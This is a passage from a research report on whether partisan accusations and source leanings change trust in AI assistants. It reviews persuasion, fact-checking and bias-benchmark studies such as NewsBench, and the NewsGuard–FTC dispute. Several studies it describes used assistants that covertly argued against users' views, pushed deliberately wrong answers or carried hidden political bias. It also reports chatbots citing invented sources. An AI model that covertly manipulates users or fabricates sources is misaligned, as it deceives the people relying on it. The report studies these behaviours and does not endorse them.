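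A more serious limitation is that the study took place in a single sitting. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people an assistant to use for eight weeks. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. By the end, this group's attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, and 40% of the group had never had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations.

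If persuasive conversations are this rare in ordinary use, an accusation of bias can prevent little persuasion. Its larger effect may be to discourage people from asking an assistant about politics at all, as the drop in willingness to use ChatGPT again suggests. Familiarity with an assistant could also weaken the accusation's effect. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks of the field experiment, before the assistant began to argue about basic income.

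Real accusations could be more effective than the warning in the experiment. Trump's order against "woke AI" and the QuitGPT campaign come from people with followers, who can repeat the message for months. But participants read the warning moments before they talked to ChatGPT, while someone who heard a speech last week may not think of it when asking about tariffs. The researchers didn't test whether the warning still worked a day later.

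Changes in OpenAI's reputation suggest caution. Republicans view the company more favourably than Democrats do, and the gap has grown despite the attacks on "woke" AI. The Washington Times (2026) lists Nvidia, Meta and X among other firms with a growing gap in the same direction.

Participants who got the strong warning still shifted their views 72% as much as those who got no warning, and more than a fifth of them changed sides. Accusing an assistant of partisan bias weakens it as a shared source of information but doesn't stop people from listening to it.

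### When resistance is useful

Lost persuasion counts as a harm in the experiment because ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' consensus. When an assistant is wrong, the same resistance protects people. Suppose that 1,000 people disagree with an assistant that is right 90% of the time, and that the strong warning works equally well whether the assistant is right or wrong. At the experiment's rates for changing sides, the assistant would correct 310 people and mislead 34 without the warning. With the warning, it would correct 199 and mislead 22. The warning would therefore prevent 12 errors and 111 corrections. If the assistant were wrong more often than right, the warning would prevent more errors than corrections.

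People do seem to need some protection. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), talking to models secretly given a liberal or conservative bias influenced participants' opinions and decisions, whatever their own politics. Knowing that a text comes from AI isn't enough. A misleading article in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* influenced readers whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. The truth may not protect people much either. When Jones and colleagues compared human and AI persuaders, arguing for the correct answer gave the humans the clearest advantage.

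Some of the resistance in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment may also have been reasonable. Evidence can show whether rent control increases the supply of affordable housing, but whether the government should cut spending when money is short depends partly on what people want from government. Someone who isn't persuaded by ChatGPT on spending hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

A partisan warning is a poor way to help people resist ChatGPT's wrong answers, because it contains no information about which answers are wrong. A Republican who learns that Altman donated to Biden learns nothing about rent control, and has as much reason to doubt ChatGPT when it is right as when it is wrong. A warning that listed the subjects a model often gets wrong could make people more selective about what they doubt, but none of these experiments tested one.

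## Whether people accept fact-checks from a chatbot of the other side

Most assistant users never read a formal warning about its politics, but they may infer a leaning from the sources it cites. He and colleagues built one chatbot that leaned left and another that leaned right, and had 705 Americans use them to check political headlines. Correct verdicts from both chatbots moved participants' trust in the headlines in the correct direction, largely regardless of their politics. But when participants could choose between the two, most liberals and most conservatives picked the one whose sources leaned their way.

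### How the two chatbots differed

Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 and could search the web. The researchers restricted one to left-leaning news sites and the other to right-leaning ones, using a chart of outlets' political leanings from the company AllSides. They also instructed each chatbot to adopt the matching ideology and convey its principles, so the chatbots differed in their language as well as their evidence.

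The other instructions were identical. Each answer had to open with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, stay under 300 words, cite at least three of the permitted outlets and end with a follow-up question. Where possible, it also had to cite one or two fact-checking services, such as Snopes or Reuters Fact Check. Each citation appeared as a coloured badge, blue for a left-leaning source and red for a right-leaning one.

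A short tutorial listed some of the outlets each chatbot would use, including MSNBC and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. The researchers never described the chatbots as liberal or conservative.

In the first experiment, 412 people rated how much they trusted eight headlines on a five-point scale. Half the headlines were true, and both the true and the false ones included some that suited Democrats and some that suited Republicans. Participants then questioned one chatbot about four of the headlines and the other about the remaining four, in random order, and rated each headline again. The change between a person's two ratings of the same headline measures the chatbot's effect. In the second experiment, 293 other people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight headlines.

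### How far trust moved

The table shows the average change in trust, in points on the five-point scale, for each kind of headline and verdict.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True (correct) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False (correct) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
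| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

No participants rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so part of each change could come from thinking about the headline again. Rethinking can't explain much of the change, because trust in true headlines rose or fell by about a point depending on the chatbot's verdict.

A political match between reader and chatbot added little. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot's intended leaning matched the participant's, a difference that He et al. call negligible. Cliff's delta was 0.11, which means that if one change in trust were drawn at random from each of the matched and mismatched groups, the chance of the matched one being larger would be 11 percentage points higher than the chance of it being smaller.

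### When a mismatch mattered

The researchers also measured how far apart politically readers thought they and the chatbot were. Participants placed themselves and each chatbot on seven-point political scales, so a slightly liberal person who saw a chatbot as moderate was one step away from it. A separate group of 356 people had judged the political leaning of the headlines by saying how good each one would be for either party if it were true.

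For true headlines in the first experiment, the coefficient on the chatbot's distance was 0.099 (p < 0.05), and the coefficient on that distance multiplied by the headline's distance was −0.051 (p < 0.01). Each extra step between reader and chatbot therefore changed the gain in trust by

0.099 − 0.051 × (the headline's distance from the reader).

If the headline matched the reader's own position, each step between the chatbot and the reader added about 0.1 points to the increase in trust. If the headline was two steps from the reader, the chatbot's distance made almost no difference. If the headline was four steps away, each step reduced the increase by about 0.1 points, so a chatbot four steps from the reader would raise trust by about 0.4 points less than one at the reader's own position.

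A sensible but suspicious reader might behave this way. A Democrat who reads a true headline that helps Republicans can discount a right-leaning chatbot's confirmation, since a biased source would have confirmed the headline whether or not it was true. If the headline helps Democrats, the same chatbot's confirmation goes against its apparent bias and should count for more.

But the formula makes the pattern look neater than it was. When the researchers divided the chatbots into thirds (close to the reader politically, middling and distant), only one comparison was statistically significant. Trust in distant headlines rose more after a check by a middling chatbot than after one by a distant chatbot (Cliff's delta of 0.27). Close chatbots did not clearly raise trust more than distant ones, so seeming moderate may have helped a chatbot more than seeming to share the reader's politics.

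Participants also judged the chatbots' politics after using them. Someone who disliked a verdict may have then judged the chatbot to be further from their own politics, which would make political distance look more harmful than it was.

The chatbot's perceived distance made no significant difference to its effect on trust in false headlines. In the second experiment it made no significant difference for true headlines either, probably because few participants had chosen a chatbot from the other side. The direction of another result from that experiment is unclear. For false headlines, the headline's own distance had a coefficient of 0.157, which He and colleagues interpret to mean that trust fell less when the headline suited the reader. But a positive coefficient on distance should mean that trust fell less when the headline did not suit the reader, perhaps because trust was lower to begin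 with.

### Which chatbot people chose

In the second experiment, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. If there were equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, 71% of the left-leaning chatbot's users would be liberal and 85% of the right-leaning chatbot's users would be conservative. The sorting was much weaker on X, where about 61% of the people asking Grok for fact-checks were Republicans.

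The experiment's design encouraged people to choose along political lines, because the two chatbots had no brand, price or track record, and participants had little to go on except lists of news outlets with well-known politics. Someone choosing between ChatGPT and Grok also considers cost, habit and how well each one writes code. The experiment shows that people prefer a fact-checker that uses their side's news sources when that is the main difference between the options, but it doesn't show how much that preference matters when people ordinarily choose an assistant.

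The preference was also lopsided, with more than a third of conservatives and 75.4% of moderates choosing the left-leaning chatbot. Some of those who chose it may have considered its outlets more reliable, since most moderates had no side of their own to favour.

Conservatives who chose their own side's chatbot got slightly worse information. Across the two experiments, the right-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 80–86% of true headlines and 85–91% of false ones, compared with 88–91% and 90–91% for the left-leaning chatbot.

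There is slight evidence that letting people choose their chatbot could increase differences in what they trust. Before using a chatbot, liberals and conservatives trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press about equally. After the chatbots they had chosen gave correct verdicts, conservatives trusted these headlines less than liberals did (Cliff's delta = 0.17). This gap did not appear in the first experiment, where everyone used both chatbots, but the two experiments had different participants, so the contrast may not be due to choice. He and colleagues suggest that conservatives' distrust of sites such as Snopes, which both chatbots cited, could explain part of the gap.

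### Following wrong and inconclusive verdicts

When a chatbot wrongly labelled a true headline false, participants' trust in the headline fell by about a point, slightly more than when it correctly labelled a false one false. This may be because participants trusted true headlines more at the start, which left more room for trust to fall. But wrongly labelling a false headline true raised trust less than half as much as correctly confirming a true one.

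Even a verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust. A chatbot that often gives this verdict could therefore make people more sceptical of accurate news, although in the second experiment trust in true headlines rose slightly after such verdicts.

Participants in these experiments didn't learn during the task whether a verdict was right, and Jones and colleagues show that such feedback matters. In the experiment described at the start of the report, feedback helped people resist a consistently wrong assistant when they were sure of their own answer. In two earlier experiments, participants were unsure about the last question, as people often are when they consult an assistant. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of them, compared with 90% for one that had been right four times.

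Feedback helped with these questions too, but 61% of participants still adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation after seeing that it had been wrong in all four previous ones. On average, participants rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. The assistant had been instructed to argue for the wrong answers, but participants thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them.

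The questions concerned physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and most participants across the four experiments were American undergraduates. Jones and colleagues are not sure that the results extend to politics, where people hold views that are part of their identity. A strong partisan might resist a wrong answer about politics where a student would accept one about physics. But users have fewer chances to find out that an assistant is wrong about politics, and they may never check a false answer that suits their side.

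Repeated use may also leave people less able to catch errors themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged news items 21 percentage points more accurately with a chatbot's help. But when they judged new items alone just after using it, their accuracy had fallen by 15.3 points by the fourth week, mainly because they had become worse at spotting fake items.

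The left- and right-leaning chatbots that He and colleagues built were much more accurate than earlier ones. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) found that fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, which recognised only 15% of true headlines as true, did not help people tell true news from false. He and colleagues' chatbots had live search and access to human fact-checks. They recognised at least 80% of true headlines and did help people tell true news from false.

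The human fact-checks may account for much of this improvement. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, now outdated, on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. Standard models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Web search brought moderate gains. With summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best standard model reached 0.90. Those summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so the models mainly had to find the right summary and repeat its conclusion.

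A partisan assistant could therefore be accurate largely because it relies on fact-checkers who serve everyone. If its maker removed those sources to please users who consider them biased, the assistant might make more mistakes, and its users would be unlikely to notice.

### How Republicans respond to an AI label

Republicans have particular reason to see human fact-checkers as belonging to the other side. In a 2019 survey, 70% of them thought fact-checkers tended to favour one side. In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann tested whether crediting a fact-check to AI avoids this suspicion. In September 2025 she showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated Facebook feed in which fictional Donald Trump supporters shared real statements by him. Each participant saw 12 posts with misleading statements and five with true ones. Posts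 randomly carried either no label or a fact-check credited to independent fact-checkers, other users or AI.

Hegemann counted reacting to a post, sharing it or commenting on it as engagement. Her main analysis covered the 1,209 participants who engaged with at least one post. The table shows how they treated the misleading posts.

| Source named on the label | Engagement with misleading posts | Change from no label, in points |
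|---|---|---|
| No label | 57.5% | – |
| Independent fact-checkers | 56.5% | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Other users | 55.4% | −2.1 |
| AI | 55.2% | −2.3 |

AI did 1.3 points better than independent fact-checkers, although Hegemann had predicted it would do worse. This advantage held when she included people who never engaged and when she weighted the sample to resemble Republicans nationally. AI did about as well as other users.

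Participants engaged with true posts 1.5 points more often than with misleading ones when there were no labels, and 4.4 points more often when there were labels of any kind, so the labels did not simply discourage people from engaging with everything.

All these effects are small. An AI label prevented about two engagements for every 100 times someone saw a misleading post. Engagement is also a rough measure of acceptance, because a comment counted whether it praised the post or objected to it. The experiment can't show whether Democrats would have responded differently, because all the participants were Republicans.

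The finding still matters because the fact-checks went against the participants' own side. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, Hegemann (2025) suggests that participants may see AI as less biased than human fact-checkers or other users, but she did not measure this.

The experiment in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* also supports the idea that AI verdicts can seem less partisan than other labels. Some participants saw ratings of the political leaning of a story's coverage from the news service Ground News, while others saw ChatGPT's assessment of the story's accuracy. The leaning ratings made headlines seem more accurate mainly when they suited the reader's politics, and worked less well on conservatives. ChatGPT's assessments had a more even effect. But the two labels gave different information,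 so the experiment doesn't purely compare AI with people.

In the older experiments that the University of Colorado Boulder describes, AI outperformed human fact-checkers mainly among progressives, a less encouraging result. Those experiments had only 370 participants and measured belief as well as willingness to engage. Conservatives may have become more receptive since then as they grew used to AI, or an AI label may make them less eager to share a post even if they still believe it.

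### Why a chatbot's leaning did less harm than an accusation

A mismatch with the chatbot's politics made little difference in most of these comparisons, whereas the strong warning that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested removed 28% of ChatGPT's persuasive effect. The most obvious reason is that nobody accused these chatbots of bias. Participants saw coloured badges and familiar outlets and could draw their own conclusions. They also saw reasons and sources for each verdict, so they could judge more than the chatbot's politics. Readers who are warned that ChatGPT favours the other party are given that conclusion before they see any argument.

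Earlier evidence also suggested that noticing a chatbot's bias does little by itself to reduce its influence. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that participants who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. That comparison was weak because the researchers couldn't choose who would notice. DiGiuseppe and Robison later avoided this problem by assigning their warnings at random.

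The participants also had less to defend. In the warning experiment, ChatGPT argued against a belief that each person had just endorsed, whereas here people asked a chatbot about a headline that many of them had probably never seen. It is easier to accept a correction to a news story than to admit to a mistaken view of immigration or taxes.

The two chatbots may not have seemed very partisan either. Most people recognised which way each one leaned, but they saw the mismatched chatbot as only moderately more distant from them than the matched one. Both chatbots usually reached the same correct verdict and cited the same kind of fact-checking service. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens when partisan assistants contradict each other, as Grok and Perplexity sometimes did on X.

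Part of the contrast may also come from what the researchers compared. DiGiuseppe and Robison compared people who saw the warning with people who did not. The study by He and colleagues compared a left-leaning chatbot with a right-leaning one, without a neutral version. If visible partisanship made both chatbots somewhat less persuasive to everyone, that comparison would not show it. Moderate-seeming chatbots did better on distant headlines, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

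Real assistants also have names and owners. Grok's name divided Republicans and Democrats, whereas the chatbots here weren't linked to a public figure. A politician's attack on an assistant could therefore reduce trust in it more than a visible leaning in its sources would.

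## Trust in AI researchers and in studies of AI accuracy

When two assistants contradict each other, or a politician accuses one of them of bias, a good accuracy test could help people in both parties decide what to believe, but only if they trust whoever ran it. In early 2025, Americans thought less of AI scientists than of other scientists, though this had little to do with respondents' ideology. It is unknown whether Republicans and Democrats accept the same studies of assistants' accuracy. Anyone who wants to reject such a study can usually object to how the researchers chose the questions and the correct answers.

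### How Americans rate AI scientists

In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked American adults about five qualities of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general: credibility (including competence and trustworthiness), prudence (such as avoiding unintended consequences), freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to the country and to the respondent. Each survey had between 1,500 and 1,750 participants, who rated 13 statements from 1 to 5.

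AI scientists had the lowest overall scores. In February 2025 they averaged 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. People rated them nearly as competent as other scientists (3.65 against 3.91) but gave them only 2.33 for avoiding unintended consequences, their lowest score on any statement. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes.

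Liberals rated all three groups more favourably than conservatives did, but the gap was much smaller for AI scientists.

| Group rated | Survey | Liberals minus conservatives, in points | Variation explained by ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists | November 2023 | 1.32 | 31% |
| Scientists in general | February 2024 | 0.85 | 20% |
| Scientists in general | February 2025 | 0.85 | 17% |
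| AI scientists | February 2024 | 0.48 | 7% |
| AI scientists | February 2025 | 0.28 | 2% |

The last column shows how much ideology helps in guessing a person's rating. Using each respondent's ideology, rather than guessing the average for everyone, makes the typical error about 17% smaller for climate scientists but only 1% smaller for AI scientists in 2025. Ideology also did not predict support for federal funding of AI research, though it did predict support for funding climate science and science in general.

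The published surveys stop in February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office. Walter said that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*.

The small gap in 2025 may have been about to reverse. Liberals' lead had shrunk by 0.2 points in a year, and Democrats later lost confidence in AI companies while Republicans gained it. At the same rate, the lead would have disappeared by the middle of 2026, and conservatives would then have become more favourable than liberals. Two surveys can't establish a trend, but they are a reason not to treat the 2% as lasting agreement.

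Respondents may also have had different people in mind when they rated "AI scientists." Someone who thought of engineers at OpenAI was rating a company's staff, and might feel quite differently about a university team that checks the company's claims.

### Who decides which answers are correct

Both parties could trust AI researchers equally and still disagree about a study in which the researchers decide whether political claims are true. Professional fact-checkers often disagree, so the researchers have to choose whose judgement to use.

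Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 factual questions based on the same day's BBC News reporting, which also supplied the correct answers. The best systems got more than 90% right in multiple-choice form. In a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters judged AI assistants' answers and found that nearly half misrepresented the news, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds*. According to the EBU report, media organisations need to know that assistants represent their content accurately. That is a legitimate concern, but it also gives the broadcasters a stake in the result.

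People who distrust the BBC can create their own tests of AI accuracy and decide which answers count as correct. *Artificial Ignorance*, published on the right-leaning opinion site Issues & Insights, describes a test by the group Just Facts, which wrote 100 multiple-choice questions designed to elicit falsehoods popular on the left or the right. ChatGPT correctly answered 94% of the questions aimed at right-wing falsehoods and 75% of those aimed at left-wing ones. Grok scored 73% and 84%, respectively. Only ChatGPT's difference was statistically significant.

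The wording of such questions matters a lot. One question was what portion of households with children had a child who experienced hunger due to poverty "on an average day", and the correct answer was less than 1%. The answer for a whole year would be higher, and different people might get it wrong.

The mix of questions also affects which way a chatbot appears to lean. Just Facts' percentages and its total of 74 wrong answers from four chatbots are consistent with 67 questions aimed at left-wing falsehoods and 33 aimed at right-wing ones. On that split, Grok gave 11 wrong answers to the first set and nine to the second, which is a slight left lean by number of mistakes but a right lean by rate (16% against 27%). Just Facts sensibly reported rates, but a commentator could use the same data to argue that Grok leans either way.

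### How Forum AI tested four assistants

Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI systems, tried to avoid such disputes by having experts from both parties set the standards. Campbell Brown, formerly head of news partnerships at Meta, co-founded it in 2025. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Andrew Hall, one of the political scientists behind the blind ratings of political slant, is a co-author.

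The team put 3,135 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, using the versions available on May 10, 2026. Almost half of the questions came from Reddit and other places where people discuss politics. Experts wrote another quarter, and the rest were synthetic, which the team added partly to balance the set politically. All four assistants could search the web.

To score accuracy, an AI model split each answer into checkable claims. An LLM judge running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 then marked each claim true or false, searching the web where necessary. The experts' rule was to call a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it. An answer failed if it contained any false claim.

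Another judge, running on Claude Opus 4.6, assessed political tone using a flowchart based on interviews with senior journalists, policy experts and former officials. The flowchart starts with the type of question, because a user who asks for one side's case should get it, while a loaded premise needs correcting. When an answer failed, a further judge decided whether it leaned left, right or neither.

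Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports how AI assistants responded to one pair of prompts, the first stating that voter ID laws protect democracy and the second that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with each statement and Grok took the right-wing position both times, so both failed. Claude and Gemini engaged with each statement without endorsing it.

| Assistant | Answers with no false claim | Claims judged false | Answers judged neutral | Lean among answers that failed on neutrality |
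|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 91.1% | 0.85% | 74.8% | 15.5 left for each right |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 3.07% | 83.0% | 4.9 left for each right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 4.30% | 82.2% | 12.7 left for each right |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.1% | 3.62% | 70.1% | 4.2 right for each left |

The ratios in the last column make the political lean look larger than it is, because they leave out every answer that passed the neutrality test. Claude failed the test on 17.8% of questions. Even if every failing answer leaned left or right, only about 16% of all Claude's answers would have leaned left. By the same calculation, at most 24% of Grok's leaned right.

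The accuracy ranking also depends on the measure. Grok had slightly more answers with at least one false claim than Claude did, but a larger share of Claude's individual claims were false. Assistants that make more claims per answer do worse on the first measure, even if their claims are equally reliable. If every claim had an independent 4% chance of being false, an answer with 11 claims, about Gemini's average, would have a 36% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with 19, Grok's average, would have a 54% chance. A supporter of either Claude or Grok could truthfully say that the other was less accurate.

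### Where critics could attack the test

The experts agreed less about facts than about political tone. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.39 on whether claims were true and 0.72 on whether answers were neutral. Most of the disagreement about facts concerned how strictly to apply the rule. One claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably differ on how many states would have to say so. The flowchart probably helps explain the higher agreement on tone, but agreement among people trained to use its rules gives no reassurance to someone who rejects those rules. Forum AI has described the main principles but keeps the full flowcharts private, so outsiders can't apply them to the same answers.

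The judge of accuracy was stricter than the experts. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had marked false and experts had marked true, and found that the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in 60% of them. Including the claims that experts also thought false, Wilde and colleagues conclude that about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. Together, the two percentages imply that experts had originally marked true about three in eight of the claims the judge marked false. The experts' own rule was also to count ambiguous claims as true, so the published error rates are probably somewhat too high.

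A Grok user might also object that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, helped grade its own answers for accuracy. It came first by a wide margin, though that could be because it was the most accurate. The team tested its judges on answers from all four companies' models but published only combined agreement scores, which can't rule out favouritism. On tone, the Claude-based judge rated Gemini slightly ahead of Claude.

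Forum AI also scored the sources that assistants cited, with a separate mark against state-controlled media. It puts outlets such as Al Jazeera, Russia's RT and China's Xinhua in that category, but treats the BBC and NPR as editorially independent. A conservative who regards NPR as partisan might classify these outlets differently, as might a reader who relies on Al Jazeera for Middle East news. Some citations would be hard for anyone to defend, such as Claude's use of the Chinese state tabloid Global Times when asked what form of government the United States has.

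Claude nevertheless had the highest average score for sources. The score doesn't yet account for whether a source exists, although the team plans to add a penalty for invented ones. Just Facts did check, and found that 44% of Claude's sources were real and valid, compared with 57% of ChatGPT's.

Forum AI found that an answer about the midterm elections had a 90% chance of being flawed. It counted an answer as flawed if it had a factual error, a partisan lean or a citation to foreign state-controlled media. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. More than half of the election answers therefore failed only because of their partisan lean or sources, and those judgments depend most on Forum AI's standards. A headline saying that chatbots get 90% of election questions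 wrong would badly misrepresent the result.

### How companies and critics responded

Anthropic asked to review the underlying data and said that it trains Claude to be even-handed, according to The Star. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not comment. Google and Anthropic raised more specific objections when The Washington Post reported that chatbots leaned left. Google said it could not reproduce one-sided answers from Gemini, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use its products. The Post's test also found that Grok leaned left, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, whereas Forum AI found that it leaned right.

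Partisan reactions to Forum AI's test are harder to document. The conservative Media Research Center has complained that chatbots rely on left-wing media, but Fox News's report on the complaint doesn't mention Forum AI. For Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, journalists asked the four assistants to comment on their own results. ChatGPT's output included an objection a human critic could easily make: the test rewards answers that resemble professional journalism, which may not be the same as the truth.

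In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), Forum AI's researchers write that if people see its experts as one political camp, "the enterprise fails on its own terms." Yet Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that equal numbers from each party matter less than the experts' ability to set their own views aside. That may be the right way to get good judgements, but the public can count the Republicans and Democrats on a panel much more easily than it can assess their open-mindedness. Even a bipartisan panel may not win the public's trust, since in Clark and colleagues' study, safeguards against political influence did not raise trust in the economists' society.

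Forum AI also argues that ordinary raters lack the background to judge, for instance, whether an answer about Iranian nuclear negotiations is fair. Hall's earlier study instead let members of the public decide what looked slanted. Experts are better able to catch subtle errors, but people who distrust experts may find the public's verdict more convincing.

### NewsGuard's dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

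An evaluator can also become the target of a political dispute. NewsGuard, a New York company, rates the reliability of more than 35,000 news sources and other publishers, and also tests chatbots. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), it tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims circulating online and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

On May 20, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had illegally agreed to withhold advertising from some publishers, using lists that classify sites as unsuitable for brands. It wanted information going back to 2018, including NewsGuard's rating methods, customers, communications and finances.

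NewsGuard sued on February 6, 2026. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) argues that the demand is retaliation for its ratings and violates its right to free speech. It also objects to what it calls a blacklist, a condition the FTC placed on the advertising group Omnicom in a merger settlement. NewsGuard says on its website that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is wrong to see its ratings as biased against conservative publications, and that its criteria are public and non-partisan. The free-speech group FIRE, which brought the case for NewsGuard, says that low-rated sites across the political spectrum have objected to their scores.

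In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson rejects the charge of retaliation. He writes that sixteen other recipients have outstanding demands in the same investigation, and that they did not all publish what NewsGuard published. He adds that FTC staff narrowed the demand after NewsGuard complained about the burden, that NewsGuard faces no fine, and that it has not claimed to have changed anything it publishes. NewsGuard argued that its legal costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation, and Ferguson replies that every such investigation costs its recipients money.

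In November 2024, before he became chairman, Ferguson posted that NewsGuard and another organisation had led advertising boycotts to "censor the speech of conservative and independent media". NewsGuard cites the post as evidence of his motive, but Ferguson describes such statements as ordinary remarks about enforcement priorities.

A federal judge denied NewsGuard's request for a preliminary injunction because the company had not shown irreparable harm, though NewsGuard may ask again, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. NewsGuard appealed, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges also questioned its lawyer about harm. Media Matters, a nonprofit, received a demand in the same investigation, but in October 2025 an appeals court left in place an order protecting it from having to comply, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker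 (2025).

The FTC's stated case concerns advertising and ratings of news sites, not chatbot testing, and NewsGuard has continued to run chatbot tests. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes one that NewsGuard and NPR ran together, in which the chatbots did surprisingly well. But NewsGuard's name is on both the ratings and the tests, so a Republican who has heard the head of a federal agency accuse it of helping to censor conservatives has a reason to dismiss its findings about ChatGPT without reading them. A Democrat who sees the investigation as persecution might accept the same findings too readily.

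### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the findings or authorship of an AI accuracy study and compared Republicans' and Democrats' reactions. The closest studies are about scientists in general. *Public perception of scientists* tested the effect of scientists' partisan and professional characteristics, and *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues* examined how scientists' statements on disputed subjects affect their credibility.

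Pew Research Center found no major difference between Republicans and Democrats who get news from chatbots in how often they see news there that they think is inaccurate. A partisan split over published studies of AI accuracy would therefore probably have more to do with who wrote them and what they concluded than with users' own experience.

To find out, researchers could show people a short summary of an accuracy test and randomly vary which assistant comes out ahead. They wouldn't need to invent any results, because Forum AI's data show that fewer of Claude's answers than Grok's contained an error, but that a smaller share of Grok's claims were false. Each participant would see one of these findings, then rate how sound the study was. Afterwards, the researchers would give a full explanation to correct any misleading impression.

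Suppose 60% of Republicans considered the study sound when Grok came out ahead and 45% when Claude did. Suppose the figures for Democrats were 45% and 60%. The partisan effect would be (60 − 45) − (45 − 60) = 30 points.

Many voters don't know Anthropic, so ChatGPT might be a better comparison for Grok. Just Facts' two sets of questions rank Grok and ChatGPT in opposite orders, but the sets also differ in political slant, so participants might be reacting to the questions rather than to which assistant ranked higher.

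Different versions of the summary should also credit different people. Some participants could read about a Republican member of a bipartisan panel, others about a Democratic member, and others only that independent experts had set the standards. Another group should see the results for "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", which would show how members of each party judge the method when they don't see brand names.

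The sample would have to be large. If ratings are measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the partisan effect is 2/√n, where n is the number of people in each combination of party and result. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, researchers would need about 784 people in each of the four combinations, or 3,136 in all. An effect of 0.2 is about the size of the effect that DiGiuseppe and Robison's strong warning had on economic beliefs. Comparing different authors would take a sample several times as large.

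A partisan effect could appear even if people were reasoning well. Someone with good grounds for thinking Grok accurate should be more suspicious of a study that finds the opposite, just as a doctor would question a surprising test result. Researchers should therefore ask participants beforehand how accurate they think each assistant is, and compare Republicans and Democrats who gave the same answer. They could also offer a cash prize for correctly answering a difficult factual question and let participants choose which assistant to consult. Participants who call the study biased but pick the assistant it ranked higher probably believe more of it than they admit.

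## The federal neutrality requirement and the search for a shared test

Since December 2025, US federal agencies have had to include a political neutrality requirement in new contracts for large language models, so companies that want to sell these models to the government must comply. But agencies have no agreed way to measure neutrality, and existing tests give conflicting results even on which way Grok leans.

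### What the order and the guidance require

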